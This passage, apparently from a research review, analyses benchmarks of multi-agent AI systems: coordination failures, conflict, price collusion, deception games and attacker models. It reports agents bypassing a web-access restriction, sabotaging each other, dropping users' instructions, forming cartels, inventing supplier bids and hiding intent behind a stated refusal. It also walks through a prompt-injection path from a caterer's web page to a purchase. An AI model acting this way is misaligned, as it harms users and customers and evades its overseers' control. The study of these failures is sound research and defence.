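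Shekkizhar and colleagues report that three MAST modes disappear: repeating a step, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation. Together these made up 20.7% of the failures labelled in MAST. They argue that these failures require a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own history. This is only partly convincing, because an agent with a private history can still forget or repeat itself. They describe agents that keep asking other agents for something they have already been told is unavailable, but they classify this as a failure to integrate the replies, so the repetition seems to have moved to another category. They also set out to study failures that come from separation and to leave aside general weaknesses of models, and that scope would exclude some MAST modes by definition.

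Automated agents did much of the tagging for the new taxonomy, with people checking the consequential cases, and each company's models ran mainly in that company's own scaffolding. Because of these limits, Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims about which failures occur but not about how often.

A taxonomy built from one kind of system can miss the failures of another, and its failure frequencies transfer even less well than its categories. Withholding information accounts for under 1% of the failures in MAST, probably because those agents seldom held private facts that mattered. Frequencies differ even between MetaGPT and ChatDev, which both simulate a software company. With the same model on the same tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two MAST groups but 1.56 times as many verification failures. ChatDev has separate testing and review phases, which may explain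 the contrast.

Researchers nevertheless apply MAST to new kinds of system. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses its 14 modes to describe errors in teams that adapt their own structure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which a group anchored on a midpoint while seeking consensus, a failure that did not fit any single mode cleanly. The paper lists mode 2.4 as the nearest match and describes it as agents settling on different interpretations of the same target, but in the current version of MAST, mode 2.4 is withholding information. Counts from different papers are comparable only if the numbered labels mean the same thing in each.

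### Two agents and one codebase

MAST classifies failures after they occur. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses tasks designed so that two agents would interfere with each other's work unless they coordinated. In each task, the agents each add one feature to the same real open-source library, and each sees only the description of its own feature. Both features may, for example, change the routine that saves an image. The agents work in separate copies of the code and cannot see each other's changes, but they can send each other messages at any time. Each can take up to 100 actions.

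To score a pair of agents, a program first tries to merge their changes, and a small language model resolves trivial conflicts such as different indentation. If a conflict remains, both agents fail. Otherwise, the program runs the tests for both features on the combined code, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. Human experts wrote a joint solution for every set of features, so success is always possible.

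The 652 tasks come from only 34 starting points. A pool of n features yields n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six features in one library give 15 tasks. The evidence is therefore less varied than the number of tasks implies.

Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half as often as a single agent building both features. The average drop across all five models tested was smaller, about 30%, because the weaker models did poorly even alone. These results are for 2025 models and are weak evidence about current ones.

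In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also brings an extra feature, part of this fall may occur simply because more features have to pass. Suppose that every feature passes independently with probability q. The two-agent result gives q² = 0.686, so q is about 0.83, and the expected success rates are 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The observed rates are clearly lower, which suggests that larger groups did coordinate worse, but that this accounts for only part of the drop.

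The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models, but it did not significantly improve success. Khatua and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing where the agents edit from what they build. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would change and still failed, because they never discussed the values their code should use.

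The researchers read 50 failed traces by hand to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for instance by reporting a finished change that was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as an unanswered direct question. Assigning traces to these categories requires interpretation, and 50 traces are a small sample.

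Khatua and colleagues suggest that models may learn in training to distrust claims they can't verify, which would make it hard to rely on a partner whose work they can't see. Shekkizhar and colleagues found nearly the opposite in newer agents: in their traces, no agent ever went back to a source to check a colleague's factual claim. The tasks and models differ, so both accounts could be right. The remedies are similar, though. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents paste the exact interface they have agreed on into their messages, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents checked only where the scenario's rules required it.

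### Larger teams

CooperBench lets the agents organise the work themselves. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead varies how the team is organised. Its benchmark, MSEval, contains ten web applications from a university course and ten ways of organising a team. In a pipeline, the work passes from architect to programmers to tester. In other arrangements, a project manager directs the agents or they rotate through the roles. The team builds an application from a requirements document, an automated grader tests it and scores it from 0 to 100, and the agents get up to three rounds to improve it.

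The effect of organisation depended strongly on the model. For an instant-messaging application, the best scores over the three rounds were:

| Model | Lowest-scoring arrangement | Highest-scoring arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | project manager, 86 | adversarial testing, 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | testing first, 72 | one squad per feature, 97 |
| GLM-5.2 | testing first, 64 | adversarial testing, 92 |
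| DeepSeek v4 Flash | rotating roles, 47 | project manager, 89 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | open-source-style review, 43 | pipeline, 90 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that pipelines did best across the projects and that heavy management made results worse. On this application, however, the project-manager arrangement scored worst with GPT-5.5 and best with DeepSeek v4 Flash. If each score comes from a single run, as the design suggests, some of the spread is also due to chance. The scores show that organisation can matter a great deal, but not which coordination failure lowered a result.

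Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes much larger teams. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game for the web. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Each run lasted 12 hours. Anthropic tested five models with three prompts. The first told the agents to form teams, the second listed the teams to form, and the third made one agent chief executive.

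All the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and incomprehensible interfaces. The prompts made little difference, which seems to conflict with the large effects in MSEval. One possible reason is that MSEval enforces its arrangements through the program that runs the agents, whereas Anthropic only described them in its prompts. Another is that differences are hard to detect when every game is poor.

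To compare how the agents worked together, Anthropic measured two things. The first was the share of pull requests that the group merged. A pull request is a proposal to add a set of changes to the main version of the code. The second was code sharing, the extent to which agents worked on files that others had also written. If agent *a* wrote a share p of file *f*, its code-sharing score is

S(a) = Σ p(a,f) · [1 − p(a,f)] / Σ p(a,f),

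with both sums taken over all files. An agent that writes every line of its own files scores 0, and one that makes small contributions to other agents' files scores close to 1.

Groups of 80 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Groups using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but this may overstate how much coordination improved, because the typical agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had both a high merge rate and a relatively high degree of code sharing.

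An invented example shows why the merge rate can mislead. Suppose teams A and B each have two agents that write two files and open ten pull requests. In team A, each agent writes one file alone, so nothing can conflict and all ten requests merge. In team B, each agent writes half of both files, and eight requests merge. Team A has the higher merge rate, 100% against 80%, but its code-sharing score is 0 while team B's is 0.5. Only team B had to reconcile overlapping work. Team A's requests would merge even if its files didn't work together, for example if one agent stored a sword's strength as a number and the other agent's code expected a word.

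Keeping to separate files is often sensible, and human programmers do it too, so a low sharing score is not a failure in itself. But it means the merge rate provides little evidence about what would happen in work that the agents cannot divide so neatly.

Copies of the same model can also conflict because they make similar choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch (a separate line of work in the repository) the same name. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and run on different models.

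### Groups that fail to pool their facts

Engineering decisions often depend on facts that only one member of a team knows. Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile" task, which psychologists have long used with human groups. Four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The facts that all four know favour the wrong option, but each agent also has private facts that would reverse the choice if the group pooled them. The group gets the answer right only if its members mention their private facts and the others give those facts enough weight.

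Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups using Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in pooling the evidence.

If four voters chose at random between the two options, the correct one would win the required majority of at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31% of the time. A score of 36% is therefore slightly above chance. Most groups did about as well as random voters or worse, and the lowest score suggests that discussion reinforced the misleading evidence. The test also shows that the rarity of withheld information in MAST reveals little about settings where private facts decide the outcome.

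Making the agents more trusting would not be a safe fix. In a related Anthropic experiment, agents received reports from several sources, one of which sometimes lied, and made worse decisions because they were too trusting.

### Which failures matter for safety?

Many of the failures in these tests mainly waste time and money. Abandoned pull requests, unplayable games and features that won't merge are visible, and ordinary testing usually catches them before anyone relies on the result. But even repetition can do damage outside the team if the agents share a limited resource. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

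Failures that make unfinished or unsafe work look finished are more serious, because they mislead the people or agents who might have stopped it. These include verification failures and false claims that a document is missing. Task success scores are a poor indicator of these failures. In a sample of ChatDev runs, Cemri and colleagues found incorrect verification in 20% of the successful runs and 25% of the failed ones.

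The agents' permissions matter as much as the type of failure. When ChatDev's product officer overrules the chief executive, the result is a worse program. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a security agent tried to block a software release because it could not rule out a malicious component, but the release agent shipped the software anyway. The experimenters had privately instructed the release agent to cover up the problem, so the case isn't evidence that agents would do this unprompted. It does show that the security agent could not enforce its objection, because nothing in the system required the release agent to obey it.

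Some safety failures raise the score. In another scenario, agents that were not supposed to have web access had to report the result of a football final. One agent found that it could still reach its model provider's servers and used a search tool there to get the answer. The team received full marks. A benchmark that measured only correct answers would have counted bypassing the restriction as good teamwork.

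The same symptom can also result from an accident or an attack. *LumiMAS* (2025) maps hidden malicious instructions and tampering with an agent's memory onto MAST modes that include drifting from the task and ignoring another agent's input. An operator therefore cannot tell from a MAST label alone whether to rewrite a prompt or look for an intruder. MAST labels also do not cover every kind of harm between agents. In a separate Anthropic test, agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other, which is conflict rather than a coordination failure.

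A group of agents that can't combine two software features will probably struggle to combine the parts of a complicated cyberattack, but the hidden-profile results suggest that coordination can improve abruptly. A higher coordination score is evidence that the agents could cooperate better on harmful tasks as well as on software development.

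## How do benchmarks measure conflict and collusion between agents?

Agents that build software together usually share a goal. In tests of conflict and collusion, agents have separate goals, so the designer has to decide whether cooperation counts as success or failure. These tests range from a single choice between two options to a simulated year of running a business, and they differ in whether researchers tell the agents to misbehave.

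### Dilemmas with two choices

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, reduce conflict to one decision. Each of their 1,535 scenarios puts two parties in a high-stakes situation where each picks one of two options without knowing the other's choice. The best-known structure of this kind is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player's payoffs satisfy

T > R > P > S,

where T is the payoff for defecting against a player who cooperates, R is for mutual cooperation, P is for mutual defection, and S is for cooperating with a player who defects. Defecting pays more whatever the other side does, since T > R and P > S, yet both sides prefer R to P. In one scenario, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

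Cobben and colleagues started with 1,612 entries from the AI risk repository and had GPT-5.1 pick out the 604 that involve strategic interaction. GPT-5.1 paired each entry with every game that could fit it, out of six classic games. It then wrote a story for each of the 1,816 pairs and graded the stories for realism and fit with the game. The 1,535 that passed form the benchmark. A model that grades its own stories may overlook its mistakes. Two people classified 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs and agreed with each other on 26, so the games are at least recognisable.

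The first version of *GT-HarmBench* had 2,009 scenarios and reported socially beneficial choices in 62% of cases, a failure rate of 38%. The second version had 1,535 scenarios and the same failure rate, and the current version has 1,535 scenarios and a failure rate of 39%. All three results cover 15 models. Stricter filtering alone cannot explain the drop in scenarios, because the first set was larger than the current pool of 1,816 candidate stories.

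For the main score, a model plays both sides of a story, and the program adds the two players' payoffs. The model succeeds if its choices give the highest possible total.

| Game | The difficulty | Scenarios | Average success | Success with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting always pays more individually | 490 | 47% | 25% |
| Chicken | Each side wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% | 25% or more |
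| Stag Hunt | Cooperation pays best but is risky if the other side plays safe | 317 | 57% | 25% |
| Coordination | The two sides only need to choose the same option | 180 | 80% | 50% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match, but each prefers a different option | 141 | 47% | 50% |
| No Conflict | None, included as a check | 28 | 100% | 25% |

The last column, which follows from the games' rules, shows that the two scores of 47% mean different things. Models did much better than chance in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but slightly worse than two players choosing at random in the Battle of the Sexes. A model playing both sides of that game never coordinates with itself if it picks each side's favourite option.

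The overall 39% also mixes different failure modes. In Hammond and colleagues' scheme, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken test conflict, while Coordination tests miscoordination. Based on the averages in the table, the two conflict games account for nearly three-fifths of the failures. The overall figure is also a poor guide to any single model's performance, since success in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer versions have replaced several of them.

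The way a scenario is presented affects the results. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of socially best outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, models reached mutual defection in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Testing only abstract games would therefore have shown far more conflict than testing with stories did.

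The players never exchange a real message, and each answer reads more like advice to a person than like an agent's action. Self-play also pairs a model with an opponent that reasons the same way. Pairs of different models scored 6 points lower on average than self-play pairs. Copies of a model can coordinate on bad choices as well as good ones. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Anthropic found that its agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

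Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve outcomes by adding institutions to the stories. A trusted mediator who recommends an action to each side raised success by 31 points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages, because models that expected the other side to swerve often went straight.

### Agents with incompatible orders

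Benchmarks need to observe more than a single choice to show how a conflict escalates or how agents get out of it. Anthropic studied this with three agents running on the same model, each on its own virtual machine. All three were told to rewrite a Python program stored on a fourth machine, but each was given a different target language. The agents did not know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

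Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- *Force*: one agent locks the others out.
- *Passivity*: all but one of the agents refuse to take further part.
- *Truce*: all the agents agree to a resolution, for example by standing down.
- *Not settled*: the conflict is still going on when the episode ends.

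With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

The 98% figure overstates how often Mythos 5 agents were peaceful, because Anthropic also counted runs as truces when one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. In a live system, the forceful action could already have caused damage before the reversal. Anthropic therefore concludes that a more capable model doesn't necessarily coordinate better, since it can also take forceful action faster.

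A truce may not be what the agents' users want either. In many of the successful episodes, agents cleaned up, explained the clash and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losing agents then gave up their users' instructions, although the choice of language was the users' to make.

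The experiment is a propensity test, because nobody told the agents to sabotage anything. But Anthropic wrote the conflict into the agents' instructions, so the percentages measure how agents behave once such a conflict exists, not how often one arises. The situation is at least plausible, because Anthropic modelled it on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment.

### When can a cartel last?

In both of these tests, agreement between agents is the good outcome, but among competing sellers it may be a failure. *GT-HarmBench* leaves customers out of its score, so even if one of its scenarios concerned prices, two sellers that kept prices high together would receive the highest score.

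Anthropic tested collusion with a Bertrand game, a standard economic model of price competition. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10 wholesale, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, all buyers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the buyers equally. If the sellers set prices only once, the price falls to cost, because a rival can undercut anyone who charges more.

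If they meet repeatedly, an agreement to keep prices high can hold because cheating today costs a seller its profits later. Suppose that *n* sellers share a total profit of Π per round, and that any cheating starts a permanent price war with no profit for anyone. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what one unit of profit in the next round is worth now. It is lower if sellers are impatient or if the game may stop. Keeping the agreement is worth

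Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … = Π / [n(1 − δ)].

A seller that undercuts by a tiny amount takes almost the whole of Π once and nothing afterwards. The agreement is therefore stable if

Π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 2/3 (about 0.67) for three sellers and 7/8 (0.875) for eight. Suppose, for example, that buyers want 24 units per round, the sellers agree on a price of 12, and δ is 0.8. With a profit of 2 per unit, the total profit per round is 24 × 2 = 48.

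| | Three sellers | Eight sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller's profit per round | 16 | 6 |
| Value of keeping the agreement | 80 | 30 |
| Value of undercutting | just under 48 | just under 48 |
| Is the agreement stable? | yes | no |

In Anthropic's experiment, agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list of offers.

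The formula gives the conditions under which an agreement can last, but it doesn't predict that sellers will make one, since selling at cost is also stable at every discount factor. In the experiment, agents that pursued only their own profit quickly tried to reach the collusive outcome.

The published results don't test the formula, because Anthropic reports no discount factor and does not compare small groups with large ones. A direct test would end the game with a known probability after each round. With a 20% chance of stopping, and sellers that value future profits as much as current ones, δ is 0.8, so the theory allows collusion among at most five sellers. If eight agents still kept prices high, they would be colluding in a case where the theory predicts competition.

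The result without a private channel is harder to interpret. Competition would also lead to equal prices, because undercutting would push every seller towards the wholesale price of 10. Prices that match to the penny are a sign of collusion only if they stay well above cost. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion and may be right, but it does not state the price, and the matching alone isn't enough to establish collusion.

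### A year of running a business

In the current single-player version of Vending-Bench, a benchmark from the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It manages stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with disruptions, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, each agent has its own machine at the same location as its rivals, which leads to price wars, Futurism reports. The agents can also email each other.

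The benchmark scores agents by how much money they have at the end. This doesn't measure collusion, so researchers find cartels by reading what the agents wrote. In a contest in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 faced Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 told one rival it was already coordinating with another seller, and proposed common prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers while keeping its own cheap ones secret.

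Andon Labs wanted to see which strategies emerge without a prompt to collude or deceive, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Petersson, one of the benchmark's creators. But the instructions were not neutral. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the agent was told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". A model could reasonably read this as permission to break rules, especially if it believes it is playing a game, so the results may not carry over to a business that tells its agent to obey the law.

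Later reports show the behaviour weakening and then returning. Anderson wrote that the misconduct disappeared after Anthropic changed how it trained Claude Opus 4.8. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the model still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors. It found none of the earlier deceptive or power-seeking tactics. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that those tactics had returned. When Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion.

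NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety* reports that in other business simulations Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten (by Fisher's exact test). The Arena result is in the same direction, which makes a real difference more likely.

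Collusion is hard to count, as one Fable 5 run shows. The model refused an invitation to fix prices, writing that it "can't and won't enter into any agreement", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A count of agreements would include this run as a refusal, even though the full trace shows the agent aiming for the same prices without an agreement. As in Anthropic's pricing game, the verdict depends on whether collusion requires an explicit deal or only a coordinated result.

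By August 2026, the contestants were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). According to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

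This is the undercutting step in the formula for a stable cartel. Sol would earn 65 cents on about a third of the bottles by keeping the deal. If all buyers chose the cheapest machine, it would earn 64 cents on every bottle by cheating, nearly three times as much in total, until the others responded. Three patient sellers who set prices throughout a simulated year should be able to sustain an agreement, so Sol's behaviour shows that a cartel can fail even where theory allows it. A single label would reveal little about this case, because the proposal was an attempt at collusion, while the price cut betrayed the other sellers but benefited customers.

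Scoring agents by money can reward misconduct. Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented supplier bids. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. A developer who trained models to score higher on this leaderboard without reading the traces could easily make them more collusive.

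### Secret teams in a party game

Agents in the business tests choose whether to collude, whereas in a social deduction game the rules determine who colludes. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses the party game Avalon, with three good players and two evil ones. The evil players know who their partner is, while most good players know only which side they themselves are on.

Players discuss and publicly vote on teams for up to five missions. Each team's members then secretly vote to pass or fail the mission, and a single fail vote usually makes it fail. The evil side wins if three missions fail. If three missions succeed, the evil side can still win if its Assassin correctly identifies Merlin, a good player who knows everyone's side.

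In the main tests, Light and colleagues had a language model play one role and simple rule-based programs make the decisions for the others. They recorded how often the model's side won, how often the Assassin found Merlin and how accurately good players judged the others' loyalties. With discussion allowed, GPT-3.5 won 66.7% of its 30 games as the Assassin. The rule-based Assassin won 61.8%.

GPT-3.5's high score mainly reflects an Assassin that worked out who Merlin was, rather than successful deception. GPT-3.5 never won those games by sabotaging missions. All its wins came from naming Merlin, which it did with twice the accuracy of a random guess among the three good players. Light and colleagues suspect that the players gave away their identities when they talked, so the language models speaking for the other players may have been careless. The Assassin's partner was a rule-based program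 that ignored the discussion, so no two language-model agents were colluding.

Light and colleagues came closer to testing collusion in 60 further games where GPT-3.5 played every role. The evil side won 48.3% of the games through sabotage and another 35% by identifying Merlin, for a total of 83.3%. Even so, the evil players often revealed their side, despite prompts telling them not to. These early results come from an old model and don't show how well current models can deceive.

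### What deception games can show

As the 2025 survey argued, a high score in a deception game is poor evidence that agents would collude without being told to. An agent that lies well in Avalon might still refuse to lie to its employer.

The usual reply is that capability still sets an upper limit on risk. Suppose that agents attempt secret collusion on a share *q* of occasions and succeed in a share *s* of their attempts. The rate of successful collusion is

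q × s ≤ s.

A deception game requires agents to attempt deception every time, so its result estimates how often an attempt succeeds. If agents can keep a plot secret only 20% of the time when ordered to, then successful secret plots should occur on at most 20% of occasions when nobody gives the order. This limit holds whatever the agents' motives are, which is useful because motives are hard to measure.

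The argument is sound, but it depends on s being the same in the game and in real use. Collusion may be easier outside the game. Avalon players know there are traitors among them and use the discussion to look for them, whereas a company may not suspect its agents. Matching a competitor's public price also requires no lies, so a model that constantly reveals that it is a traitor in Avalon could still do it. The test must also draw out the model's best performance. Allowing discussion raised GPT-3.5's win rate as the Assassin from 26.7% to 66.7%, and a better prompt or a newer model could raise s again.

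The limit is also useful only when it is low. If agents succeed in 95% of their attempts, the real rate of collusion could be anywhere from zero to 95%. Deception games can therefore give some reassurance about weak models, if the real task is at least as hard as the game. For a model that does well in these games, only a test that lets the agents choose whether to collude can narrow the range.

### Who decides to collude?

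Newer collusion tests have moved beyond party games. They include the three in Li and colleagues' audit and NARCBench (2026), which uses workplace scenarios. In most of these benchmarks, the researchers still arrange the collusion, so the results show agents' capability to collude rather than their propensity to do so, even when the setting is realistic.

| Test | Setting | Where the collusion comes from |
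|---|---|---|
| AvalonBench | Party game | The rules assign secret teams |
| ColludeBench | Markets, auctions, peer review | Researchers plant a hidden scheme |
| NARCBench | Workplaces | Researchers set up colluding groups |
| MultiAgentFraudBench | Social platforms | Researchers cast some agents as fraudsters |
| Colosseum | Sharing resources, scheduling meetings | Researchers open a secret channel and see whether agents misuse it |
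| Vending-Bench Arena | Rival businesses | Agents choose it while trying to maximise their balance |
| Anthropic's pricing game | Market | Agents choose it while trying to maximise profit |

ColludeBench and NARCBench mainly test methods of detecting collusion, so it makes sense that both plant it. Researchers need to know which groups were colluding to measure how often a detector misses collusion or raises a false alarm. The resulting scores don't show how often agents would collude if left alone.

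Colosseum comes closer to a propensity test. Most of the models it tested tended to collude when they had a secret channel, but they often agreed on a plan in their messages and then didn't carry it out. Scoring only the messages would have overstated the harm. In the Fable 5 run, however, the model refused in its message but planned to match prices, so the messages alone would have understated the harm.

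Detectors face the same problem. A detector trained on planted schemes may look for hidden messages or signs of deceit, but sellers that simply follow each other's public prices may produce neither. To catch that behaviour, an auditor would have to compare the prices with those that competition should produce, as economists do with human sellers.

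## How do security benchmarks represent an attacker in a multi-agent system?

Security benchmarks add an attacker who wants the group of agents to do something its users don't want, whereas in the pricing games and business simulations the agents colluded for their own gain. The benchmark's designer decides where the attacker starts, what it can change and what counts as damage. These choices vary so much that two benchmarks can report the same attack success rate for unrelated events.

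### From the attacker to the damage

Yang and colleagues offer a common way to describe these choices. They trace an attack from the attacker's starting position, through the points where agents interact, to a failure of the whole system. The attacker can start in one of four positions:

- *Outside content*: the attacker controls a web page, document or service that an agent uses.
- *User*: the attacker gives the system instructions through its normal interface.
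- *Member agent*: the attacker controls one or more agents in the group.
- *Shared infrastructure*: the attacker controls something that the agents depend on, such as the coordinator, the shared memory or the program that routes messages.

Attackers in the same position in a multi-agent system can have different abilities. For example, one who controls a member agent may only be able to send false messages, while another may also be able to use that agent's passwords.

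An invented example shows how an attack can pass through all six points of interaction in the framework. A company uses a team of agents to order a cheap lunch for 12 people. A caterer has added a line to its web page to convince AI agents that office orders must come from its most expensive menu.

| Point of interaction | What happens there | In the lunch example |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Something enters the system | A research agent reads the caterer's page |
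| Message transfer | One agent's output reaches another | The research agent tells the planner that the expensive menu is compulsory |
| State propagation | Stored information affects later work | The planner writes the menu into the shared plan |
| Collective commitment | Separate outputs become a group decision | Two reviewers read the same summary and approve the plan |
| Authority transfer and action | An agent uses or delegates a permission | The purchasing agent pays with the company card |
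| Detection and intervention | A check can notice or stop the attack | A monitor sees a valid order from an authorised agent and lets it through |

The caterer had no right to spend the company's money, but its words reached an agent that did. Yang and colleagues call this a transitive authorisation failure. Each step looks reasonable by itself, so the problem is visible only to someone who traces the order back to the web page. In their own example, outside content similarly passes through trusted agents to one that can run code or send email.

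Authorisation failure is one of seven system-level risks in the framework. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, and the last column of this table shows how many they assign to each risk. The counts overlap because one evaluation can test several risks.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted group decision | The attacker changes a vote, consensus or other joint decision | 30 |
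| Steering | Interaction pulls the group away from its authorised goal | 29 |
| Containment failure | The attacker's influence spreads beyond the agent where it entered | 27 |
| Loss of independence | Agents that should judge separately coordinate secretly or rely on the same source | 21 |
| Confidentiality breach | Protected information reaches an agent or outsider who shouldn't have it | 21 |
| Authorisation failure | Instructions or permissions have effects beyond their original purpose | 20 |
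| Loss of availability | One attack blocks or uses up resources that other agents need | 16 |

In the lunch order, the two reviewers also lose their independence because both rely on the same summary, even though they seem to confirm each other.

Even the count of 16 evaluations of availability may overstate the evidence, because Yang and colleagues name only one study as direct evidence for this risk. That study examines CORBA, an attack in which blocking behaviour spreads from agent to agent.

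Coverage is more uneven for the attacker's position. Of the 44 evaluations, 34 include an attacker who controls a member agent, 15 include one who is a user, and 10 each include one who works through outside content or shared infrastructure. Almost half consider only a member attacker. This position is easy to simulate because a researcher can add hostile instructions to one agent's prompt. But such a test starts after the attacker has gained control of the agent, so it doesn't measure how hard gaining control would be. Attacking through outside content may require the least access (the caterer only had to edit its own website), yet it is among the least tested positions.

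### Four benchmarks and their attackers

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) and *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) test whether an attacker can make a group of agents misbehave. *AgentLeak* (2026) and *MAGPIE* (2025) test privacy.

| Benchmark | Attacker | Agents | Tasks | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMAS | An outsider, a user, or one or more members | Teams of four | 300 attacks in education, law, finance, healthcare and news | Usually, an agent uses a malicious tool |
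| ACIArena | Someone who corrupts one agent or alters messages | Six existing multi-agent systems | 1,356 cases in maths, coding, science and medicine | The final response fulfils the attacker's aim |
| AgentLeak | Any of the four positions | A coordinator and workers | 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and business | Private information appears in an output, message or shared memory |
| MAGPIE | None | Negotiating agents | 200 negotiations | An agent reveals what it should have kept private |

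Kavathekar and colleagues assume an attacker who knows each agent's role and tools but not the details of the underlying model. The tools are simulated, so a tool for posting on social media just returns a message that the post succeeded. The most effective attacks changed the user's request. When agents chose who would act next, falsely claiming that someone in authority had made the request worked in 82% of cases, averaged over ten models. Hostile instructions in a tool's output worked in 27% of cases when a central agent directed the work, but in 56% when the agents took turns in a fixed order.

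Collusion was much less successful. In the tests that used AutoGen, a framework for building agent teams, two agents instructed to collude achieved their goal in at most 16% of cases for all but one combination of model and team structure. The agents almost never refused, but most of these attacks failed because the two agents didn't both carry out their parts. Poor coordination therefore protected the system. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models improve, so this protection may disappear.

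An and colleagues limit the attacker to one malicious agent that cannot see the system's internal workings. The attacker may try to take over the task, disrupt it or extract secrets. On coding tasks with GPT-4o-mini, takeover attempts succeeded every time against two of the six systems, MetaGPT and LLM Debate, but only 20% of the time against CAMEL, a system in which agents play assigned roles. CAMEL solved just 14% of the coding tasks without any attack, so it may have resisted mainly because it was bad at following instructions, including the attacker's.

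Self Consistency, another of the six systems, is a form of repeated sampling, so it may not be a multi-agent system by Yang and colleagues' definition.

Testing several attacker aims exposed a weakness in one defence that testing disruption alone would have missed. The defence repeats the user's task to remind agents what they should be doing. When MetaGPT used it on coding tasks, the success rate of disruption attacks fell from 80% to zero, but that of attacks to extract secrets rose from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues suggest that the attacker's request for secrets was part of what looked like the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforced the request.

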